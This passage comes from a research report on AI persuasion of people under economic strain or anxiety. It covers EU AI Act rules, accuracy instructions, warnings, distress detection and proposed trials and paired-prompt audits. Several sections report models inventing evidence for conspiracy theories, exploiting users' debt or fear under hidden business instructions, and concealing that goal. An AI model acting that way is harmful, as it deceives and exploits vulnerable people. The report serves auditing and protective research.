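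One reviewer pointed out that a true loop also requires the chatbot to affect the user. The evidence for such an effect is weak, since the simulated users pressed their case only slightly less forcefully (by 0.12 points) after a safer reply. But they had been instructed to keep pursuing their intent, whereas a real person might have calmed down, argued or closed the app.

### Older and newer chatbots

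Newer chatbots were generally safer than older ones, except for xAI's Grok models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the nine, had the best average. It also played all the users, so their messages may have been unusually easy for it to handle. It scored the individual turns too, including its own. A separate check found that models rated their own conversations 0.9 points less concerning than other models did. But Sonnet's low overall scores came from Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the chatbots tested.

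All nine chatbots came out between May 2024 and September 2025, so their scores may not reflect how safe the chatbots people were using by late 2026 were. The improvement between generations suggests that newer ones could be safer.

### What simulated users cannot show

SIM-VAIL can reveal weaknesses in chatbots but not how common they are. Its simulated users were instructed to try to draw out bad behaviour, which most distressed people are not trying to do, so the University of Oxford warns against treating the results as estimates of how often chatbots behave this way in ordinary use. The test could also miss problems that take more than ten turns to develop or that depend on a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

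The doctors rated the simulated messages 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average, and 80% of the ratings were 4 or 5. But they saw only one message at a time, and a message can sound genuine even if a real person would never have continued the conversation that far.

SIM-VAIL also scored what the chatbots did, not whether anyone believed or obeyed them. Using simulated users to measure belief or obedience would be risky. A language model playing a person in debt might accept a terrible loan because debtors in its training data often seem desperate. Researchers would first have to show that simulated debtors respond to persuasion as real ones do.

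None of the 30 profiles is about economic strain. The manic user planning large bets is overconfident, not short of money. In the peer review file, Weilnhammer and colleagues say future versions could vary users' demographic and social backgrounds, so the method could be extended to simulated users in financial trouble.

### An indebted job-seeker

Tests could usefully add a simulated user who is out of work and in debt, paired with one who is out of work but financially secure.

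| Detail | Indebted job-seeker | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Aged 38, lost a warehouse job two months ago, no mental illness | The same |
| Money | Two months behind on rent, with £3,000 of credit card debt | Rent paid, with £6,000 in savings |
| Question | Whether to sign up for a £1,500 course that promises a job | The same |
| Intent | To get the chatbot's approval | The same |
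| Tone | Calm | Calm |

The two users should send identical messages for the first few turns, except for one sentence about money. Both are calm so that the effect of debt isn't confused with that of distress. Adding a frightened version of each would help researchers separate the effects of economic strain and expressed state anxiety. The control would have the same problem to solve as the indebted user, unlike SIM-VAIL's healthy users, much as in a paired-prompt audit.

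Good advice should differ between the two people. A chatbot should warn the debtor more strongly about the cost, and perhaps mention free debt advice. The judge should therefore look for behavior that would be wrong with either person, such as accepting the job guarantee without question, leaving out the total price or inventing a deadline.

The judge could also score each reply twice, first without any references to the person's finances and then with them. If the replies to the debtor scored worse even without those references, the chatbot probably treated the debtor worse. If they scored worse only once the judge knew about the debt, the chatbot might have given both people similar advice that was more dangerous for the debtor.

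A third version of the job-seeker should have the same debts but not mention them, because real people may leave out such details, and the chatbot then can't take them into account. Even disclosure may not be enough. Kempermann and colleagues found that including as many as five facts about a vulnerable user in the question did not fully make up for the lower safety ratings.

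## Rules and safeguards for people in economic or emotional distress

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" in a way that leads to significant harm. The ban can protect people who are deep in debt, but it probably doesn't protect people who are only anxious.

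### What a regulator must show

In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to interpret the ban. They are non-binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. Under the guidelines, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. Someone put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it. This can be the developer or a business that uses the developer's system.
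2. The system exploits a vulnerability that people have because of their age, disability or specific social or economic situation.
3. This exploitation has the aim or the effect of substantially distorting someone's behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The regulator must also show a plausible causal link from the exploitation to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

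Suppose an online lender runs a chatbot that answers questions about overdue bills. When users mention debts, it recommends the lender's €1,000 loan, due in a year with €600 in interest. It never mentions that a local credit union would charge €100 in interest. The first condition is easy to establish because the lender uses the chatbot.

The second is harder. The guidelines apply "specific social or economic situation" mainly to lasting conditions such as extreme poverty, but temporary ones, including unemployment and over-indebtedness, may also count. Someone with debts they can't repay therefore has a good claim to protection, while someone who is late with one phone bill may not. The regulator would also have to show that the chatbot exploited the debt. The guidelines give a very similar example, an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes who are in a dire financial situation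 with advertisements for predatory financial products. If the lender's chatbot recommended the same loan to everyone, including people with healthy savings, the regulator would find it harder to argue that the chatbot exploited debt in particular.

A chatbot might also learn to push loans on indebted users without anyone intending it, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the few users who rewarded it. Under the guidelines, a system that disadvantages poor people by accident does not automatically exploit them, but a company does if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is likely, and fails to correct it.

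For the third condition, the regulator could compare the loans that similar borrowers choose with and without the chatbot. It wouldn't have to prove that the lender meant to distort anyone's behaviour, or that the chatbot appreciably impaired users' ability to make an informed decision. The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) does require proof of that impairment. The European Commission says the requirements differ because vulnerable people are already less able to make informed decisions and protect themselves.

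The borrower in the example loses €500 by not going to the credit union. The guidelines set no minimum amount for significant harm, but a loss that is tolerable for most people can be significant for someone in a vulnerable group. The regulator's case would be stronger if the €500 led to missed rent, or if thousands of borrowers had taken the loan.

The guidelines also assume that disadvantaged people are more susceptible, describing them as usually less digitally literate and less able to recognise or counteract exploitative AI. The experiments in earlier sections do not establish this for people in debt, so a company could dispute the assumption in a particular case. The ban can still be justified, because the same bad loan can do more damage to someone with no savings.

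### Does the ban cover anxiety?

The guidelines do not list anxiety among the protected vulnerabilities, so readers have to infer its status from the passages on disability and economic situation. The table gives a likely reading for the four conditions relevant to this question.

| Condition | Example | Protection under Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Economic strain | A borrower who can't repay their debts | Possible, because over-indebtedness may count |
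| Economic threat | An employee who fears redundancy | Unlikely while the person still has the job |
| State anxiety | Someone waiting for a biopsy result | Unlikely |
| Trait anxiety | Someone who has always worried easily | Only if it amounts to a disability |

Disability includes long-term mental impairments that, combined with other barriers, hinder a person's full participation in society. A severe and lasting anxiety disorder could qualify. Ordinary worry seems closer to loneliness, which the guidelines exclude because anyone can experience it, whatever their social or economic group.

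Article 5(1)(a) may still protect anxious people, because it bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques whoever the target is. One example in the guidelines is a system that uses sounds or images to increase users' anxiety until they behave in a way that causes significant harm. A chatbot that falsely told a worried employee that an insurance offer expired at midnight might also break this rule, if buying the policy caused enough harm.

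It would be much harder to act against a chatbot that gave an anxious person a one-sided selection of true facts. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, which they describe as transparent and respectful of a person's ability to choose. But they note that under EU consumer law, even accurate information can be misleading if a business presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions.

### Amendment and enforcement up to December 2026

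In July 2026 the EU amended Article 5 but left point (b) unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

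No case under Article 5(1)(b) appears to have become public by early December 2026. Regulators have started with other problems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) dates the first test of the Act's enforcement to October, and Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Until an authority or a court decides a case about vulnerable people, it will be unclear how much debt counts as over-indebtedness and how large a loss counts as significant.

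### Company frameworks and the EU code

Article 5 applies to particular AI systems and uses, while separate rules in the Act cover the general-purpose models that chatbots run on. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

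The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its section on manipulation focuses on large populations and powerful decision-makers, but also mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics.

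Google DeepMind similarly added harmful manipulation in September 2025 to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out when a model's abilities call for extra precautions. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company's manipulation experiments help it assess whether a model has reached this threshold.

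The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle it through other means, such as rules for how its models behave and restrictions on political campaigning.

Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, also made no commitments on persuasion, because the company thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. Anthropic's rules for customers are more relevant to people in economic trouble. They prohibit abusive practices that exploit people because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. This prohibition closely follows the wording of Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act. The rules also prohibit promoting payday loans to exploit vulnerable people.

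None of these versions requires a developer to report results separately for people in debt, anxious people or any other vulnerable group. A developer could therefore comply without noticing a problem that affects only some users. If a chatbot persuaded 10% of indebted users and 1% of the rest to take out a harmful loan, and one user in twenty were in debt, the overall rate would be 1.45% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%).

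### Instructing a model to be accurate

A developer can also protect people by changing how the model argues. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with Americans who were unsure whether the theories were true. The researchers allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence in one study and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in another. The table shows how much participants' belief in the conspiracy theory changed on a 100-point scale.

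| Instruction | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Must be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the accuracy rule, people moved away from the theories by only 1 point more than they moved towards them. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so participants showed almost no discernment on average. With the rule, the difference was 6.4 points, a large gain for one added instruction, and the rule only slightly reduced the model's ability to correct people.

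Two things seem to have produced the gain. First, the model did not promote the theory in 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Second, the overall average implies that when the model did argue for the theory, belief still rose, but by roughly 8 points, compared with about 12 without the rule.

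Those remaining 8 points are a concern for financial advice because a model can mislead people without making false claims, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A loan chatbot under the same instruction might correctly say that the money arrives today and that thousands of customers have used the service, but leave out the total cost. An accuracy rule for lending would also have to cover omissions.

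The study is limited because Costello and colleagues recruited the two groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to one instruction or the other. They also label the results of the accuracy study exploratory. An instruction protects users only if the person who writes it wants to be accurate, and a dishonest lender would leave it out.

Developers can build a similar limit into the model itself, but most of the models tested in a further study lacked one. The researchers told four newer models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% of conversations, and belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

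Correcting the claims afterwards also worked. After GPT-4o had used invented evidence to argue for a theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims, and belief in the theory dropped 15.4 points, to below where it had started. A correction like this could help someone who has accepted a false belief but not yet acted on it, but it can't cancel a loan contract they have already signed.

Costello and colleagues also used a causal forest to look for people who were easier to persuade. They estimated that belief change differed by 17.5 points between people who heard the case for a theory and those who heard the case against it in the least persuadable quarter of participants, and by 39.1 points in the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade both for and against a theory, consistent with the Canada and Talk2AI results, while frequent AI users and more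 educated people were somewhat harder to persuade. The reported characteristics do not include income, debt or anxiety, so it is unknown whether the accuracy rule protects people in distress as well as it protects others.

### Lessons about AI

Lessons are meant to make users harder to mislead, however the model behaves. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, an interactive tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate model answers and choose the replies that would earn the highest reward. Some exercises involve persuasion, such as writing a message to convince someone to lose weight.

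The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no good reason, or recommended a hotel. The tutorial lowered the odds of persuasion by 42%.

A 42% reduction in the odds means that the number of people who give in falls by less than 42%. If the chatbot would persuade 40 of 100 people without the tutorial, it would persuade about 28 with it, which is 30% fewer. The estimate is very imprecise. After allowing for the type of request, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 1% to a 66% reduction in the odds.

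It is unclear whether the tutorial improved people's judgement or only made them warier. Each of the three requests, including the one for charity, persuaded a smaller share of the people who took the tutorial. Among those who paid, though, they gave more to the charity on average than people who hadn't taken it ($71.81 versus $62.45) and less to the malicious chatbot ($43.18 versus $60.82). This could reflect better judgement, but it compares small groups of people who had already decided to pay.

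Fan and colleagues accounted for education and experience with AI, but they do not report results by income or anxiety. They also did not test whether people under strain would choose to take such a tutorial. Someone facing eviction may not have the time or patience to learn how companies train language models. A shorter lesson would be easier to deliver, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports that a brief one before a conversation can help. But that research was on political arguments, so it doesn't show that such a lesson would protect borrowers.

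### Warnings and labels

A warning can reduce persuasion but leave people worse informed. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other side of politics, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party.

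Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 points among those who saw one, so the warning cut persuasion by 28%. Only 22% of the warned group completely gave up the misconception, compared with 34% of the unwarned group. Warned participants still listened to the chatbot, but they wrote more and argued more to defend their side.

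The chatbot had instructions to be truthful and argue for the consensus among economists, so the warning probably harmed most participants. Because no chatbot argued for the misconceptions, the trial can't show how the warning affected discernment. The researchers report no results by income or anxiety.

Labels that only identify AI as the author seem to do even less. In a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, about 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by 9.7 percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI had written the message did not clearly change its effect, although nearly everyone believed the label. The result was similar across education levels. The study also compared people by age, party, prior knowledge and experience with AI, but not by debt or anxiety.

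Such labels can still help prevent impersonation. The AI Act requires chatbots to be identifiable as AI, which makes it harder for a scammer's chatbot to pose as a relative in trouble. But someone who knows that a loan adviser is a machine may find its advice just as convincing. In the eBook experiment described earlier, even labelling the promoted books as sponsored and adding a warning made no clear difference to what people chose. For a person in debt, knowing the total cost of a loan is probably more useful than knowing who or what wrote the sales pitch.

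### Detecting distress and adapting replies

The measures described so far treat all users alike. A chatbot could instead look for signs of distress and adjust its replies. If a user mentioned an eviction notice, it could stop promoting products, state the total cost of a loan first and suggest free debt advice. If a user sounded frightened, it could check the facts behind the fear before discussing what to buy. Changing only the tone could make replies less accurate, because models trained to sound warm made more errors with upset users.

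The best argument for this is that good advice depends on a person's circumstances. Parts of the idea are also easy to put into practice. The chatbot in Velez and colleagues' pilot was told to stop arguing with distressed users, and in SIM-VAIL one safer reply improved the rest of a conversation with a simulated user. None of the trials described here tested whether detecting distress protects real people from persuasion.

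False alarms are a serious problem because most users are not in crisis. OpenAI estimates suicidal planning or intent in 150 of every 100,000 weekly users. Suppose a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 135 people correctly and about 4,990 incorrectly, so fewer than 3 in 100 of the people flagged would be at risk. Ordinary money trouble is much more common, so a larger share of those alarms would be correct, but it is also harder to recognise because a joke about being broke can look much like a sincere statement of hardship.

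The harm from a false alarm depends on how the chatbot responds. Someone who didn't need a reminder of a loan's full price loses a few seconds reading it, but could lose a home if the chatbot refuses to discuss loans. In the example above, there are about 37 false alarms for every correct one, so a special response does more good than harm only if it helps a person in crisis more than about 37 times as much as it hurts someone flagged by mistake. A link to a helpline might meet that threshold, but locking the person's account probably would not.

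Even a chatbot that detected distress perfectly could be paternalistic. It might treat a real need for cash before payday as poor judgement. If users seem worried, it might also withhold the arguments or financial options they came for. A chatbot can avoid much of this by explaining the risks and leaving the decision to the user.

Another objection to detecting distress is privacy, because a company has to infer people's mental health or finances, often from remarks they made for another purpose. If it stores those inferences, a hacker could steal them or a later owner of the company could use them differently. People who know that a chatbot is looking for signs of distress may also stop mentioning their debts, and the chatbot would then give them worse advice.

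EU law treats health data as especially sensitive. The July 2026 amendment lets companies use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias in AI systems, but only when other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. This might allow a developer to test whether its chatbot gives anxious people worse advice, if such a difference counts as a bias likely to harm health or fundamental rights. The amendment does not require developers to run this test, nor does it permit them to monitor everyone's mood permanently.

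The most troubling possibility is that a company could use the same detector to target distressed users. The score a chatbot uses to decide when to protect a user also indicates when that user may be most willing to accept a bad offer. The European Commission gives a similar example of manipulation, in which a system secretly reads consumers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A model could also learn to target users without anyone planning it if its developer gave it the distress score while training it on user approval or sales.

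A developer could reduce this danger by not using the score for advertising, pricing or training, and by deleting it when the conversation ends. Outside auditors would have to check this, since users can't see how the score is used. Alternatively, the chatbot could replace the hidden detector with a direct question, asking before it recommends a loan whether the repayments would make it hard to cover rent or food. The user would then know what information the chatbot was using and could decline to answer.

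Much of the protection can apply to everyone, without detecting who is in distress. A chatbot can show every borrower the total cost of a loan, avoid inventing deadlines and disclose who pays for its recommendations. These rules would help people who never mention their distress, and they would work even if distressed people turned out to be no easier to persuade than anyone else.

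## A trial and an audit that could detect a difference

Two studies could fill much of the gap in the evidence. A large randomised trial could test whether AI more easily persuades people who are short of money or anxious. An audit could test whether chatbots give worse advice to people who mention debt or fear. The audit would be cheap enough to repeat for every new model, but as Gausen notes, only a trial can measure the effect on people.

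### The design of the trial

The trial would have five steps:

1. **First survey:** participants answer questions about economic strain, economic threat, anxiety and their opinions on several policies.
2. **Reminder:** about a week later, a randomly chosen half get a mild reminder of economic threat. The others do a neutral task of the same length.
3. **Conversation:** within each half, the computer randomly assigns half the people to a placebo chat, a quarter to a chatbot that argues accurately for a policy, and a quarter to one that argues for the same policy with misleading claims.
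4. **Outcomes:** everyone gives their opinion on the policy again and decides whether to sign a real petition for it.
5. **Follow-up:** the researchers ask for everyone's opinion once more a month later.

The first survey should ask about specific events, such as missing a rent payment or borrowing to buy food, because people with the same income can have very different degrees of financial trouble. A separate question about the chance of losing a job would cover economic threat. Measuring trait anxiety requires a full questionnaire, not just two questions as in Talk2AI. The researchers should measure state anxiety immediately before and after the reminder. They should leave a week between the survey and the reminder because questions about unpaid bills also remind people of money trouble, and would affect the people doing the neutral task too.

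For the reminder, participants might read a short, true report about layoffs and write a few sentences on how their household would manage with less income. The chatbot should then argue about a policy unrelated to money, such as ending the twice-yearly clock change, so that the reminder doesn't give people a new stake in the policy.

A petition suits this trial better than a donation because signing costs no money. The researchers could add a task with money at stake, in which the chatbot recommends the worse of two ways to receive a small bonus. They could then pay every participant the better amount, whichever option the participant chose.

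The follow-up should go ahead even if the first results are disappointing. Velez and colleagues planned a follow-up survey four weeks after the final one but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. Their trial therefore can't show how long the much larger effect of the open conversation lasted.

### What each comparison can show

The researchers would first compare the persuasive conversation's effect on financially strained people with its effect on everyone else. They would randomize who gets the conversation but not who is in debt, so a larger effect among strained people could come from something else about them, such as their trust in chatbots. The comparison can identify a group that needs protection, but it can't show that paying off people's debts would make them harder to persuade.

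Chance decides who gets the reminder, so if the conversation persuades people more after it, the reminder is the cause. But the result would apply only to a few minutes of thinking about lost income, which may have little in common with years of debt. The researchers would also have to check that the reminder made people more anxious, since O'Donnell and colleagues found that brief reminders of scarcity have little effect on thinking. Even if it did make people more anxious, it might also have distracted them, so the researchers could not attribute the whole effect to anxiety.

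A better way to test the effect of financial strain itself would be to relieve it, as Kaur and colleagues did when they paid some workers early. Researchers could promise £100 to every strained participant, then randomly choose half to receive it a week before the conversation with the AI and pay the rest afterwards. If those still waiting for the money changed their views more, lack of money would be the likely cause.

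Testing accurate and misleading arguments separately would help show whether strained people are more open to evidence or less discerning. Suppose most people move 8 points for accurate arguments and 4 for misleading ones. Strained people who moved 12 and 4 points would be more open to evidence, while strained people who moved 8 and 8 would be less discerning. If a trial mixed the two kinds of argument in equal parts, the average would be 8 points in both cases, and researchers could not tell them apart. The two chatbots should make equally long arguments with about the same number of claims, because making more claims may itself persuade people.

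### How many people the trial needs

The main comparison needs about this many people:

*N* = 4σ²(2.8 ÷ δ)² ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)]

- *N* is the number of people who complete the trial, with half in persuasive conversations and half in placebo ones. The 4 comes from this equal split.
- δ (delta) is the smallest gap between the two groups' persuasion effects that the trial should reliably detect.
- σ (sigma) is the spread that remains in people's final answers after the researchers adjust for their earlier ones.
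- *p* is the share of participants under economic strain.
- 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, which gives the trial 80% power. This means an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ if it exists.

A reasonable choice for δ is 0.09 SD, a quarter of the effect of the open conversation about basic income. That trial also suggests a value for σ. Its standard error was 0.027 SD with 1,406 people in unequal groups, which implies a σ of about 0.485. This is only an approximation, because Velez and colleagues do not report the figure. It is well below 1 because they adjusted for several earlier answers from each person, including some from just before the conversation. If a quarter of participants are strained:

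4 × 0.485² × (2.8 ÷ 0.09)² ÷ (0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4,900

Without good earlier answers, σ would be close to 1 and the trial would need about 20,600 people. The table shows the same calculation for the other comparisons, each for a difference of 0.09 SD.

| Question | People needed if σ = 0.485 | People needed if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conversation persuade people overall? | 900 | 3,900 |
| Does the reminder make the conversation more persuasive? | 3,600 | 15,500 |
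| Does the conversation move strained people further than others? | 4,900 | 20,600 |
| Do misleading arguments alone move strained people further? | 7,300 | 31,000 |
| Are strained people less discerning? | 9,700 | 41,300 |
| Does the reminder affect strained people's susceptibility more than other people's? | 19,400 | 82,600 |

Detecting a gap between strained people and others takes more than five times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. In practice the gap is probably much smaller than the overall effect, and so even harder to detect. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains a common rule of thumb. With two equal groups, the standard error of the gap is twice that of the overall effect, so detecting a gap of the same size takes four times as many people. If the gap is only half as large, the number quadruples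 again, to 16 times as many. Here the groups are unequal and the gap is a quarter of the overall effect, so detecting the gap takes about 85 times as many people as detecting the overall effect. Around 57 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.36 SD.

A trial that about 9,700 people completed could answer every question in the table except the last. In the basic income trial, 81% of participants answered the final survey. At that rate, about 12,000 people would have to start.

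### What could mislead the researchers

An unreliable anxiety questionnaire would make a real link between anxiety and persuasion look weaker. If 60% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in anxiety and the rest is noise, the trial needs about 67% more people (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67) to detect the same link. The researchers should also use each person's full score, because dividing people into "anxious" and "calm" halves would treat someone just above the middle the same as someone with severe anxiety.

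The worst-off people may never enter the trial. Of the nearly 5 million voters whom Velez and colleagues emailed, only 7,099 started the first survey and 2,566 answered the final one. Of the people who remained, 62.5% had voted in 2022, compared with 45.5% of those invited. In Florida, where voter records include race, the Black share fell from 11.0% of those invited to 6.2% of those who finished. The records do not include income, so they cannot be used to check whether poorer people were more likely to drop out.

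Online panels may have the same problem, since someone whose phone contract has lapsed can't answer a survey. Researchers could also recruit through debt advice charities and food banks, and lend people a device. Recruiting more strained people would also reduce the total sample needed. The main comparison would need about 19,200 people if 5% of them were strained, but about 3,600 if half were.

Testing many subgroups can easily produce false positives. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64% even if no characteristic matters. The researchers could use a stricter threshold for each test, but *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) warns that testing characteristics one at a time then leaves little power to find real differences. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 would nearly double the number of people needed for each test. It would be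 better to name one main comparison in advance and label everything else exploratory, including any search with a causal forest.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes two other ways to find a false difference. One is to split people at the median of some characteristic after a planned test has failed. The other is to claim a difference because an effect is statistically significant in one group but not in the other. Suppose a message moves strained people by 0.12 SD and others by 0.08 SD, each with a standard error of 0.05. Only the first effect is significant, but the gap between the two effects is 0.04 SD with a standard error of 0.07, so it could easily be due to chance.

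Strained people may also support a policy so strongly at the start that their support can't rise much further. The researchers could avoid most of this ceiling effect by using the first survey to choose, for each person, a policy that they rate between 30 and 70 out of 100.

### Is it ethical to worry people who are short of money?

One reason to include financially strained people is that they may most need protection, and a trial without them would reveal little about how to protect them. A true report about layoffs is also no more upsetting than the daily news. But even a mild reminder could upset someone facing eviction, and people who badly need the payment may not feel free to refuse to take part. Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes because they consider it indefensible to induce real harm in an experiment.

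Before people agree to take part, the researchers should tell them that they may read about money problems and talk to a chatbot that makes inaccurate claims. This warning could make participants more sceptical than usual, but hiding the risk from people in difficulty would be worse. Anyone should be able to skip the reminder or leave with full pay. Like the basic income trial, this trial should have software that immediately alerts the researchers to sensitive conversations. A small pilot could check that people's anxiety returns to normal before they leave. The researchers should exclude people in an acute crisis, even though the results would then not apply to them.

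The researchers should also correct the misleading claims on the same day. Akbulut and colleagues ended their studies with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood. After a same-day correction, the follow-up can't measure how long the effects of misleading arguments last, but it can show whether the correction worked.

Paying some people early avoids much of the ethical problem, because it relieves worry instead of causing it. But detecting a difference of 0.09 SD between those paid early and those paid late would take about 3,600 financially strained people, and paying each of them £100 would cost £360,000. Half of them would still have to wait for money they need, so the wait should be short.

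### Auditing a chatbot with paired prompts

In a paired-prompt audit, researchers send a chatbot two messages that are identical except for one sentence, such as a mention of debt or fear, and compare the replies. It takes much less work than simulating conversations, and researchers control exactly what the user says.

In the closest existing example, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions, such as whether an airline customer should take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. They first recorded which option each model recommended on its own, then gave it hidden instructions from a business to promote the other one. Some customers wrote that money was "extremely tight" and others that it was "not an issue". A second pair of messages described the customer as either very anxious or calm.

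They counted a reply as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason to take the promoted option, decide immediately or stop asking others. To measure targeting, they compared how much the business's instructions increased exploitation with each message:

targeting = (increase when the customer mentions a problem) − (increase when the customer mentions the opposite)

When the instructions only stated the goal, targeting among the nine open-source models was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for anxiety. Models often told customers short of money that the cost was a saving or an investment, and promised anxious customers emotional relief. When the instructions also told these models to hide the goal, targeting for money trouble was still 10.2 points, but targeting for anxiety disappeared. Some models did much better, including GPT-5.4-mini, which exploited customers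 who were short of money less than those who weren't, and GPT-6.1-sol, which hardly ever promoted the business's option.

Other audits found that models recommend expensive products more often to richer people. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the personal details of 32 invented users who made identical requests. Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models to favour sponsored flights that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flights to 64.1% of richer users and 48.6% of poorer ones. But in another test, where users asked to book a different flight, two of the models brought up the sponsored one more often to poorer users when they reasoned before replying.

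An audit should therefore include a third message that does not mention money. In the flight tests by Priyanshu and colleagues, personal details raised the average recommended price by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poorer ones, compared with a model that knew nothing about the user. Comparing only rich and poor users would have combined these changes into a single gap of $136.

The researchers should send each message many times through the same app that consumers use. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, found that chatbots often changed their product recommendations when they were given the same request again. If 5% of replies to one version of a message contain a false claim and 10% of replies to the other do, researchers need about 430 replies to each version to detect the difference reliably. The replies should cover many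 different decisions, because repeating one question 430 times reveals little about other questions. To test longer conversations, researchers could adapt the method of *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), which used matched three-message conversations and varied the type of vulnerability only in the last message.

### Scoring the replies

People who don't know which version of the message the chatbot received should score each reply for pressure, falsehood and one-sidedness. One-sidedness should include leaving out an answer the user needs. The scoring guide in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) gives a good example. A grieving person asks whether they will inherit their mother's debt. A reply that offers only comfort fails, because in most US states children generally don't inherit such debts and collectors may suggest that they do.

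However, blind scoring can miss exploitation. Jiang and colleagues examined 4,226 replies that counted as exploitative with one version of the customer's message but not with the other. A program given only the reply classified them no better than chance, while one also given the message was right 96% of the time. After the blind scoring, a second group of people should therefore read each reply together with the user's message. General-purpose AI models are poor substitutes for these readers, because without special training they averaged at most 62% accuracy in telling exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk, compared with 50% for guessing.

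### Results that should lead to action

The researchers should decide which differences between the replies would count as a problem before they see the results.

| Audit result | Response |
|---|---|
| More false claims, invented deadlines or missing costs when the user mentions debt or fear | Stop the chatbot advising on that subject until a new audit shows that the problem is gone |
| Replies that use the user's debt or fear as a reason to buy or hurry | Do the same once human readers confirm it, even if such replies are rare |
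| An expensive recommendation when the user asked for the cheapest option | Fix it, whether the user is rich or poor |
| Equally misleading replies to everyone | Fix it for all users |
| A difference only in price or tone | Ask a financial adviser whether it serves the user |
| More cost warnings or offers of free debt advice for users in debt | None, because this is good advice |

When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. This is a clearer fault than a price gap when users haven't asked for the cheapest option, since a richer user might prefer a more comfortable flight. Setting a maximum price nearly closed such gaps for most of the capable models, so a chatbot could ask for one before it recommends anything.

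An audit may not reveal who is responsible for manipulation. When the instructions told a model to hide its goal, the two people who checked replies for Jiang and colleagues correctly judged whether a business had set that goal only 56% and 66% of the time. A regulator would therefore need to see the instructions before accusing a business of ordering the manipulation, but the business should fix harmful advice whatever its cause.

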